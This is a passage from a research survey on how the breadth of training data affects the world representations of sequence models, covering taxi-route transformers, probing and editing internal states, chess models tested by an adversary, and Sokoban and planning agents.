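where x is a prompt, y is a complete response drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the trained model. It is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better.

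This matters when we can sample many responses and keep the best. Suppose each prompt has one correct response, which the data always give. The model gives that response a probability of 2% on half of the prompts and one in a million on the other half, so Cov_100 is 0.5. With 100 attempts, the model finds the correct response 87% of the time on the first half and almost never on the second. Reinforcement learning after pretraining probably faces a similar limit, because it can reward only responses the model sometimes produces.

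Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can achieve good coverage before it achieves a low KL divergence. For example, if one response in 1,000 is of a rare type, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 examples contain none. The fitted model may then assign that type a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001. When a model gives a recorded response 1/N of its true probability, its log loss on that response is higher by ln N, so a model can't have the lowest loss if it does this often.

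For simple model classes, the resulting bound on Cov_N hardly depends on the length of the response, while the KL divergence can grow in proportion to it. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. In these experiments, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving, and for large N coverage predicted success better. Their main theorem assumes realizability and exact minimisation of the loss, and it is useful for a task only if the data contain good responses to that task.

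Later training can reduce this coverage. *TailSFT* (2026) identified 11 combinations of training set and benchmark where ordinary fine-tuning caused a net loss of coverage, estimated by converting the success rate of single attempts into the rate expected from 16 independent attempts. A method that filters the fine-tuning data maintained or improved coverage in all 11.

The coverage profile Cov_N reverses the comparison made by the concentrability coefficient C. C is large when the policy visits states that are rare in the data, while Cov_N is large when the model rarely produces responses that are common in the data. A model can therefore have a good coverage profile and still have a large C. The clone that steers wrongly on 1% of road steps completes a perfect 100-step drive with probability 0.37. The expert's drive is thus only 2.7 times less likely under the clone than under the expert,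 which is below the threshold of 3, so Cov_3 is 0. Ten attempts would include at least one perfect drive 99% of the time. Yet the clone's C is infinite, because the clone sometimes reaches the verge and the expert data contains no verge states.

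## Route predictors trained on shortest paths and on random walks

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, where the output can be checked against the real map. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists the origin and destination, then one compass direction per move, then a token that ends the ride. The sequence omits the intersections along the way, so the model has to infer the taxi's position from the moves.

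There are three training datasets. The first contains the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014. The second contains the shortest routes under 50 different sets of random street delays, which imitate traffic. The third contains random walks, which start at a random intersection and make between 3 and 100 random moves.

| Training routes | Rides | Tokens | Passes through the data | Parameters |
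|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.12 billion | Until overfitting | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 5 | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1 | 1.5 billion |

Vafa and colleagues trained both sizes of network on each dataset and analysed whichever did better on held-out routes. As a result, only the noisy-path and random-walk models are the same size. The noisy-path model processed more tokens in total (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), but the random-walk model was trained on three times as many different rides.

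All three models perform very well on ordinary measures. Their top prediction is almost always a legal turn, and they find valid routes for 96 to 99% of unseen origin-destination pairs. The shortest-path model finds the true shortest route for 97% of those pairs.

### Compression and distinction

For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues took two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, and the model passed if every move in those continuations also had a probability above 1% after the other route. The random-walk model passed 50% of the time, the shortest-path model 10%, and the noisy-path model 5%. The random-walk model would have passed every time if the test had checked only the next move.

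The distinction test compares routes that end in two different states and scores the model on recall and precision. Some continuations are legal from only one of the two states. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the route to that state and rejects after the route to the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after only one route that are in fact legal only from that route's end state. The random-walk model scored 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall. The other two models scored 0.35 and 0.37 for precision, and 0.20 and 0.24 for recall.

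However, low recall is only weak evidence that a model has learned a bad map. A model that perfectly imitates shortest paths gives nearly all its probability to one move, so it rejects most legal continuations even if it has learned the whole street map. Random walks use every legal turn, so a model that imitates them well accepts every legal turn. The detour test is fairer in this respect, because any legal route that reaches the destination counts as a success.

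### Detours

In the detour test, the model chooses each move, but a random legal turn replaces its choice with a fixed probability. The destination always remains reachable within the length limit. This tests the prediction that a model trained on skilled behaviour fails when forced into unusual moves. The results below are percentages of rides that reached the destination legally, with standard errors of up to 5 points.

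| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Held-out shortest-path rides average about 39 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move leaves about 68% of rides with no detour. The model completed 69%, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. When Vafa and colleagues made each detour the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the two shortest-path models did about as badly as before. The random-walk model still completed 93% of rides at a detour rate of 50%, but only 51% at a rate of 75%.

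Vafa and colleagues appear to have tested each model on held-out rides of its own kind, which probably gave the random-walk model an easier test. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that a random walk typically ends only 9 moves from its origin by the shortest route. They also tested all the models, without detours, on origins and destinations from across the map, which are typically 32 moves apart. The random-walk model's advantage was smaller on this test but still large. It made an illegal move in 8.5% of rides, compared with 28.3% for the shortest-path model and 25.3% for the noisy-path model.

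Othello shows a similar contrast. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's choices, the network trained on championship games produced a valid game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the one trained on synthetic games.

### Reading the taxi's position inside the network

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from recovering the street map. They drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, adding a false street wherever a route made an illegal move, and the result included flyovers and streets labelled with impossible directions. Correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional random errors could not explain the result. But a model with an accurate map can also give bad directions if it loses track of its position, and the routes alone don't show which problem the model has.

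Beckmann and colleagues therefore tried to decode the taxi's position from the networks' internal states. After each move, every layer of the larger models holds a list of 1,600 numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over many visits to an intersection to get its typical pattern. To decode the taxi's position in a new ride, they picked the intersection with the closest typical pattern. They counted an intersection as decodable if this method was right on at least 90% of held-out visits.

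They also tested whether the model uses these patterns. They chose two intersections that are each one move from the destination but need different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they replaced that intersection's pattern with the second's. They counted the edit as successful if the model then chose the move that is right from the second intersection.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
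|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decodable at 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Street connections decoded correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering the sense of direction | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The difference between the last two columns could come partly from the number of different rides, since nobody trained models on equal numbers of noisy shortest paths and random walks. It can't come from network size or more total training.

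The 90% cut-off exaggerates the contrast. Early in the training of a smaller random-walk model, only 21.8% of intersections passed it, although 80.4% were decoded correctly at least half the time. The results also depend on the decoding method. A linear probe, which learns the best weighted sum of the internal numbers for each intersection, decoded the shortest-path model's position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for matching to the closest typical pattern. That model therefore evidently contains information about where the taxi is. But edits based on the probe worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits based on typical patterns, so the model seems to make little use of the information the probe decodes.

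The last row of the table concerns what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. All three models have one, and changing it makes them drive towards the new direction. So the models trained on shortest paths learned roughly which way to head, but not a reliable map of the intersections.

### Having a map and locating oneself on it

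A route model can have an accurate map and still fail to identify its current location on it. In the random-walk model, the map consists of the patterns for intersections and the links between them. When the model was given the pattern for one intersection and then a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection was the most strongly activated in 76.6% of tests and among the top five in 93.3%.

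To locate the taxi, the model must activate the right pattern after each move. It updates a running estimate of the taxi's position from its record of recent positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased all past positions from rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%.

Choosing a route takes more than making legal moves. Removing the goal compass left more than 99% of the model's moves legal, but it cut the share of long trips that reached the destination from 94% to 23%.

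The model can lose track of its location because its patterns overlap. It stores 4,516 patterns in a space with about 244 effective dimensions, so they can't all be independent. The cosine similarity between a pattern and its nearest neighbour averages 0.67, so activating one with strength 100 also produces a reading of about 67 on the other.

Suppose the signal for the true intersection is 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals. The nearest wrong intersection then reads about 340, a wide gap of 169. If the true intersection's signal falls to 171, the gap shrinks to 57. Noise typically shifts each reading by 50 or more, and there are thousands of wrong intersections, so one of them may now have the highest reading. If its legal turns differ from those at the taxi's true position, the model may choose a turn that doesn't exist.

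Most such errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so the model confuses places where the same moves are possible. It can then often recover using its recent positions.

### Late in a ride and far from the destination

The position signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such cases make up 0.1% of states in held-out random-walk rides, but 5.4% of states in the test with pairs from across the map, where they account for 57.4% of illegal moves. An illegal move in that test is therefore about 24 times as likely in one of these states as in any other.

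This is a coverage gap in the random-walk data. For the test rides, the concentrability coefficient C is at least about 54. Random walks are highly varied, but they rarely wander for a long time and still have far to go. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such rides to the training data, but did not test whether that would help.

Distance to the destination itself appears to weaken the signal. Changing the destination token from a nearby intersection to a distant one, with the same origin and moves, weakened the signal in about 87% of cases. But this change also makes the moves already made less likely as a route to the destination, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of a less likely route.

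Detours cause trouble in the same way, by leaving the taxi far from its destination late in a ride. A single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than one of the model's own moves. But when 75% of moves could be forced, the forced ones mostly led away from the destination. The taxi reached states with at least 40 moves made and 20 remaining in 0.4% of held-out rides, compared with 32.3% of detour rides.

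The random-walk model's poor compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the taxi's position at the end of both routes in 146 test pairs and got the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The errors occurred later, during the continuations. When they kept the same routes and moved the destination, the pass rate fell from 98.3% for destinations 1 to 4 moves away to 16.7% for those more than 60 moves away. This model failed the compression test mostly because it got lost on the way to distant destinations, not because it treated two routes to the same intersection as different places.

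### Strengthening the position signal

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for the correct intersection to the random-walk model's internal state after every move, without retraining the model.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides across the map without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed with 75% forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
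| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This supports their account, more strongly in some tests than in others. The change removed about two thirds of the failures in the first test, a third in the compression test and a quarter in the detour test. Some detour rides fail without any illegal move, because the model stops in the wrong place or runs out of moves.

Edits at the moment of failure had larger effects. On the rides across the map, removing the noise from the position signal just before an illegal move cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Random edits of the same size cut it by at most 9% in the detour rides.

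These repairs are useful for diagnosis but impractical as a fix, because they need a separate program that has the map and tracks the taxi. They show that the model can use the correct position when that position is available. Nobody has reported the same repair for the shortest-path model, in which most intersections lack a pattern that reliably controls the next move.

### Changing the objective instead of the routes

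*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) kept the random-walk data but added a second training task. A small extra network learns to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current internal state and the next token. This encourages the transformer to carry forward a summary that it can update one move at a time, instead of searching the whole history again at each step.

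If both kinds of prediction are exact, the internal state provably contains everything in the history that helps to predict the rest of the sequence. Exact prediction doesn't force the model to discard the rest of the history, so two routes to the same corner could still produce different states. In practice, though, the added task reduced the number of dimensions the states effectively use from 160 to 53.

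Compared with ordinary next-token training of the same small network, adding the task of predicting internal states raised the share of valid routes from 97.0% to 98.7% and the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. With random detours at 75% of moves, it raised the success rate from 85% to 95%. Training the network to predict several future tokens also gave 95% but did not improve the compression score, so robustness to detours does not depend on predicting internal states.

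When Beckmann and colleagues applied their own measures to the two small networks, the added task improved the map much more than navigation. The share of street connections the researchers could decode rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, and the share of steps on which the model lost track of its location fell from 0.56% to 0.24%. But success with forced detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. Both small networks navigated better than the large random-walk model, perhaps because they were trained for six passes through the data instead of one.

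Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried something similar on the shortest-path data. Their best version learned to predict eight tokens ahead, with extra terms that pulled its predicted internal states towards those the network reached later in the ride. Compared with next-token training, it raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.143 and success with 1% detours from 69.2% to 73.3%. However, precision in telling different states apart fell from 0.357 to 0.285, and recall fell from 0.210 to 0.201.

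A possible reason is that predicting distant tokens rewards a model for treating places with a shared future alike. On a small artificial street network, Zhong and colleagues found that predicting distant tokens raised the probability of an illegal shortcut to a shared future point, though only to about one in 7,500. The extra terms reduced this probability, but not to the level of ordinary training.

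The gains on the shortest-path data are small compared with the difference between datasets. The random-walk model of Vafa and colleagues, using only next-token prediction, had a compression score of 0.50 and completed 99% of rides with 1% detours. But it was also larger and trained on many more rides, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the benefit comes from the kind of route.

### What shortest-path routes leave out

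Whether the shortest-path data has good coverage depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the taxi's position, there are 4,580 of them. But the best move also depends on the destination, so Vafa and colleagues define a state as a pair of position and destination, which gives about 21 million. Dividing the number of recorded moves in each dataset by the number of intersections, streets and pairs gives the following averages:

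| Routes | Moves per intersection | Moves per street | Moves per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 24,000 | 11,000 | 5 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 350,000 | 160,000 | 76 |
| Random walks | 970,000 | 450,000 | 210 |

Most intersections and streets therefore probably appear many times even in the smallest dataset. But a street is never part of a shortest path if another route between its ends is faster. Taxi rides also concentrate in busy areas, so some places may have little data even if the average is high.

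Coverage of pairs is probably patchy, because the average is only five moves per pair and popular destinations must account for far more than their share of the moves. But shortest-path rides start much further from their destinations than random walks do, so they may cover distant destinations better than the totals suggest.

The clearest gap is that each pair of position and destination appears with only one next move, because, leaving ties aside, there is only one shortest route between them. The data contains no examples of a taxi turning the wrong way for its destination. Other rides may use the same turn to go somewhere else, but the model has to learn that the street leads to the same place whatever the destination.

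The gap in coverage is even larger for histories. Every part of a shortest path is also a shortest path, so the data contains only one route from a given origin to a given intersection. After a detour, the taxi may be at an intersection and have a destination that both appear in the training data, but it has usually arrived by a route that no training ride could contain. The model can handle this only if it has learned that the new history and one from training lead to the same state.

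A model trained on shortest paths has little need to learn to track the taxi's position from its moves. The origin, the destination and the number of moves so far determine that position, so in principle the model could predict every move from these alone. Video models trained on skilled demonstrations can ignore an operator's commands for the same reason. In a random walk, the origin and destination give little information about the route between them, so the model has to use the earlier moves to determine which turns are legal.

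Noisy shortest paths include several routes between the same two points, so the strict version of this shortcut is not available. Yet only 17.1% of intersections could be decoded from the model trained on them. Mild variation among efficient routes was evidently not enough to make most intersections decodable, at least with that training procedure and number of rides.

None of these studies measures how many intersections, streets or pairs appear in the shortest-path data. Vafa and colleagues report only the numbers of rides and tokens. Beckmann and colleagues group states by moves made and distance remaining, and measure how often rides visit each group, but only for random walks. Vafa and colleagues have released their routes, so a direct count is possible. A fair test of coverage would also need models of the same size trained on equal numbers of shortest paths and random walks.

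## Does coverage explain brittle world representations?

A sequence model's representation of its world is brittle if the model performs well on ordinary sequences but fails when something forces it off the demonstrated path. One simple explanation is poor coverage. Data from skilled behaviour omits most states, so training on it does not determine what the model does in them.

If coverage explains brittle world representations, broader data should make models more robust, failures should cluster in states that are rare in the data, and adding those states should fix the failures. The taxi models fit the first two predictions. Training on random walks led to a more reliable map than training on shortest paths, and most illegal moves on long trips came from states that are rare in the training rides.

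### Starting where no expert would be

Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained small transformers on routes across a 20-by-20 grid, with a penalty of 1 point for entering an ordinary cell and 20 for entering a hazardous one. The expert-only routes came from a planner that avoids the hazards. In the interaction routes, a novice that ignores the hazards starts, and the expert takes over once the novice has made two consecutive moves inside a hazard. Each dataset had 100,000 routes, and the interaction routes contained only about 6% more tokens.

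When a test route started in a hazardous cell, the expert-only models failed to produce valid routes. Their training data rarely included these cells, just as expert data rarely includes the verge in the road example. Each cell has its own token, so these models had hardly ever seen the token they started from. The interaction models found the best route in some cases and a valid route in more, although no training route started in a hazardous cell.

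*Beyond Validation Loss* tests whether broader data can repair brittle models. The researchers trained the same kind of model on two datasets to predict how a robot's encoded camera images would change. Each dataset combined the same 200 expert demonstrations with 1,000 runs of a learned policy. One used runs from an early version of the policy, which covered more states, and the other used runs from the final version. Training on the early version's runs gave lower prediction error at every horizon on both tasks. The number of episodes can't explain this because it was the same in both datasets, but the test episodes came from many versions of the policy, which favours the broader dataset.

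### What the ordering of models measures

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) compares three kinds of training data for the same 9-billion-parameter language model, which learned to write plans for stacking blocks or delivering packages. The first kind was optimal plans from a planning program. The second was random walks that chose uniformly among valid actions and treated their final state as the goal. The third was random walks that never returned to an earlier state. Each training set had the same number of plans, and every trained model solved at least 97% of new problems of the size it had trained on.

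To test whether the models knew the rules, Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step and listed every possible next action. A model passed if it gave every valid action a higher probability than any invalid one. The researchers also tested the block-stacking models on problems with more blocks than the three to five used in training. All results are percentages.

| Training plans | Passes, blocks | Passes, packages | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Plan valid, 6 blocks | Plan valid, 10 blocks |
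|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 82 | 0 | 72 | 58 |
| Walks without returns | 36 | 33 | 53 | 53 | 4 |
| Optimal plans | 9 | 4 | 59 | 64 | 10 |

The first two columns repeat the taxi ordering. This ordering follows the share of valid actions that appear in the data rather than the share of states, although Emami and colleagues conclude that broader state coverage improves the recovery of a world model. The walks without returns were designed to cover more states than the ordinary walks, but they leave out valid actions that lead back to an earlier state, and they scored less than half as well.

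Like the recall measure in the taxi study, the test favours models trained on random walks, because training on optimal plans doesn't teach a model to rank a valid but pointless action above an impossible one. A linear probe on the middle layers could tell valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in all the models, so even those trained on optimal plans contained information that their output probabilities didn't show.

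### Chess models under attack

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* sets a stricter standard, under which a chess model is sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. The researchers trained transformers with 86 million parameters on six datasets. Three contained random legal games. The other three contained skilled games, taken from a database of high-quality human play, matches between Stockfish and other chess engines, and the website Lichess.

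They used four training recipes on each dataset. One was ordinary next-token prediction, and another trained the model to spread its probability over all legal moves. The other two were these same recipes with a second output trained to predict what was on every square.

An adversary then played white against each model, starting from 1,000 openings taken from the model's training games. It always moved legally, and it chose the move after which the model gave the most probability to illegal replies. These are the percentages of games in which the model either moved illegally or wrongly declared the game over:

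| Training games | Next token | Next token + board | All legal moves | All legal moves + board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.5 million | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.4 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 91.1 |
| Human database, 0.5 million | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 64.4 | 66.1 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 48.1 | 41.7 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

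Wrong endings make up a large part of some of these figures. For example, a slightly simpler adversary succeeded in 97.2% of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, forcing an illegal move in 44.5% and a wrong ending in 50.2%.

Low soundness on every dataset is consistent with the coverage explanation, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the legal sequences in chess, and the adversary searches for the gaps. It also shows that ten million games of random legal moves were not broad enough to make these models reliable. But low soundness is a poor guide to average performance. The next-token model trained on those games makes legal moves 99.86% of the time in random games without an adversary. If its errors were independent, it would still make at least one illegal move in about an eighth of 97-move games. Every model fails the adversarial test,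 so evidence about whether coverage is the cause has to come from differences between the models.

Those differences seem at first to contradict the coverage explanation, because the model trained on random play did worse against an opponent that moved at random. The next-token model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67.3% of games against this opponent, while the Lichess model failed in only 10.7%.

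Game length explains part of this. The first model's games lasted 107 moves on average and the Lichess model's 50, presumably because a skilled player soon checkmates a random one. Longer games give more chances to fail, and many of the models become suddenly unreliable after move 150, the maximum length of their training games. Illegal moves ended 9.3% of the first model's games and 4.9% of the second's, or about one per thousand moves for both. The published breakdown leaves many of the first model's failures unclassified, so these rates don't settle the comparison, but the evidence that models learn the rules better from skilled games is weak.

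The random openings also hurt the Lichess model badly, as the coverage explanation predicts. The simpler adversary beat the model in about 39% of games after openings from the model's training data, and in 67%, 79% and 86% after 10, 20 and 30 random moves per player.

Coverage depends on the training recipe as well as the games in the dataset. On the Lichess games, training on all legal moves raised the failure rate from 48% to 95%, even though this recipe teaches the rules more directly. The resulting model has no preference for good moves, so it plays aimlessly. Its games against the random opponent lasted 132 moves on average, and many probably ran past the 150-move limit. The same dataset therefore covered a smaller share of the positions the model reached.

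Adding the board output made little difference to the next-token models. With the larger datasets, the output was correct for almost every square, but the models still made illegal moves. Another adversary tried to make the board output as wrong as possible. It forced illegal moves from the Lichess model trained with that output, and 98% of them were illegal even on the board shown in the output. The model evidently did not rely on its accurate description of the position to choose its moves.

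### When broader data did worse

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model first learned from recorded play to describe the current state and predict the next one, then trained for 1,000 steps with reinforcement learning. The results below are percentages of puzzles solved, each from a single training run.

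| Data for the first stage | One attempt | At least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| The model's own play | 59.8 | 69.5 |
| Own play, labelled with the model's guesses about the states | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| Random actions | 20.2 | 50.0 |

Training on random actions in the first stage did worse than having no first stage. But every step of the random data also contained the same sentence of reasoning, "I will push the box to the target", so the model learned to repeat a fixed sentence in place of reasoning. The random play also probably contained few states on the way to a solution, because boxes in Sokoban can't be pulled and a random player can easily trap one for good.

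Chen and colleagues also counted the distinct states that trained agents visited. Agents trained with their method visited 25, compared with 40 for agents trained by reinforcement learning alone, but 48% of the 25 lay on a successful path, compared with 12.5% of the 40. This favours the concentrability coefficient over a simple count of distinct states. The third row of the table is harder to explain by coverage, because the model trained on the same play. Replacing the true states in the labels with the model's own guesses still cut the success rate by 20 points.

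Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your World Model*, varied breadth more gradually. Their world models predict the text an agent will see after an action, in settings such as household tasks, online shopping and negotiation. The agent that recorded the training data explored on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its steps and pursued its goal on the rest. A second agent then used each world model to compare five possible actions at every step, and the model's score was the reward this agent earned.

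In all four environments the researchers tested, rewards were lowest with 0% and 100% exploration data. Coverage theory predicts a peak in between, for the same reason that Kim mixed skilled and random play in the Atari data. It doesn't explain why the best share of exploration data depended on the method. Fine-tuned models did best with 75%, while models that instead looked up five similar recorded transitions before each prediction did best with 50%, perhaps because odd transitions displaced relevant ones. The researchers collected the exploration data by asking a language model to try "interesting exploratory actions", so the 100% setting is broader than random play would be.

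The grid experiment of Yu and colleagues shows another drawback of broader data. Their interaction models could recover from hazards but had not learned to avoid them. On routes where the novice would have cut through a hazard, the expert-only models generally went around it and the interaction models did not, because a model cloned from mixed data copies the novice's behavior as well as the expert's.

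Yu and colleagues fixed much of this without adding any states by putting a marker before each stretch of a route to show whether the novice or the expert was in control. With only 500 expert routes among 100,000, models trained with markers found the best route in 30% of these tests when the prompt included the expert marker. Models trained without markers almost never found it. The models trained with markers failed completely when the prompt left the marker out, but hiding some of the markers during training fixed this.

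### Necessary, sufficient or descriptive

The claim that coverage explains brittle representations can mean any of three things. The weakest version is that a model needs data on any state it can't generalise to from other states. The two versions of the road example already prove this, so it hardly needs an experiment.

The condition about generalisation matters a great deal, though. Most prefixes in held-out chess games are new, yet the models trained on large datasets still choose legal moves in more than 99% of cases. The claim about coverage is true, but it predicts little unless we can say beforehand which states a network will treat as alike. Otherwise, we can attribute any success outside the training data to generalisation and any failure to a lack of it.

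Neither the theorems nor the experiments show that broad coverage is enough for a reliable representation. The theorems also require a model class that contains the truth, enough data and successful fitting. In the experiments, among the taxi models trained on random walks, the small network lost track of its position a third as often as the large one, and adding the task of predicting internal states cut this to a sixth. Coverage was therefore not the only cause of brittleness, but the gap between random walks and shortest paths was much larger than these differences, and Beckmann and colleagues still call data the most important lever.

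Coverage theorems bound prediction error and return, so the third claim, that coverage theory describes what a model represents internally, is wrong. Two networks that give the same probabilities after every sequence have the same loss and earn the same return, even if they compute different features. Teoh and colleagues add that even a transformer that predicts every next token exactly doesn't have to summarise the past in its current internal state. Even complete coverage would not determine the form of the representation.

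The theorems also don't address the order in which a network learns. The smaller taxi network learned about legal moves and direction before it could locate itself precisely, all from the same data. Coverage theory and the limit on action information can show that the data allow a shortcut, such as copying the previous action or ignoring a command, but not that the network will learn it.

The planning models trained on optimal plans and the chess models with a board output both contained accurate information that their outputs did not reflect. In such cases, poor behaviour off the demonstrated path is evidence that the representation is weakly linked to the output, not that the representation itself is wrong.

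### A decisive experiment

None of these studies varied only the breadth of the data and then checked both behaviour and internal representation. The taxi datasets and most of the chess datasets also differed in size. Emami and colleagues matched the number of plans but not the number of tokens, and they started with a model that had already been trained extensively. Yu and colleagues came closest, but they looked only at the routes their models produced.

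A decisive experiment would use a world with known rules, such as chess or a street map. It would vary the share of random moves inserted into otherwise skilled sequences, while keeping the network, the number of tokens and passes, the training objective and the distribution of sequence lengths the same. It would repeat each condition with several random starts.

As in noise injection, the random move would appear in the prefix and the expert's choice would be the label. A chess engine or a route planner can supply that label in any state. Every model would then learn to imitate the same expert, and the models would differ only in the states they were trained on.

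Where the random moves go also matters. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) calculates how many episodes a dataset needs to contain 90% of the feasible moves in an unfamiliar test, and finds that targeted randomness needs far less data. Another condition could reach common positions through unusual move orders, which would separate the effect of rare positions from that of rare histories.

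All the models would be tested on the same positions after the same forced moves. The researchers would count how often each position, or an equivalent one under a similarity rule fixed in advance, occurs in each training set. If coverage is the whole explanation, a model's error on a position should depend only on that count, not on which dataset the model was trained on. If models trained on purely skilled play still did worse on positions that were equally common in both datasets, something other than coverage would be contributing, such as a shortcut that training on skilled play encourages.

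The last step would be to edit the position represented inside each network, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi, and see whether the next move changes to match. If the edits worked equally well in every model, narrow data would have damaged the models' behaviour but not their representation of the world.
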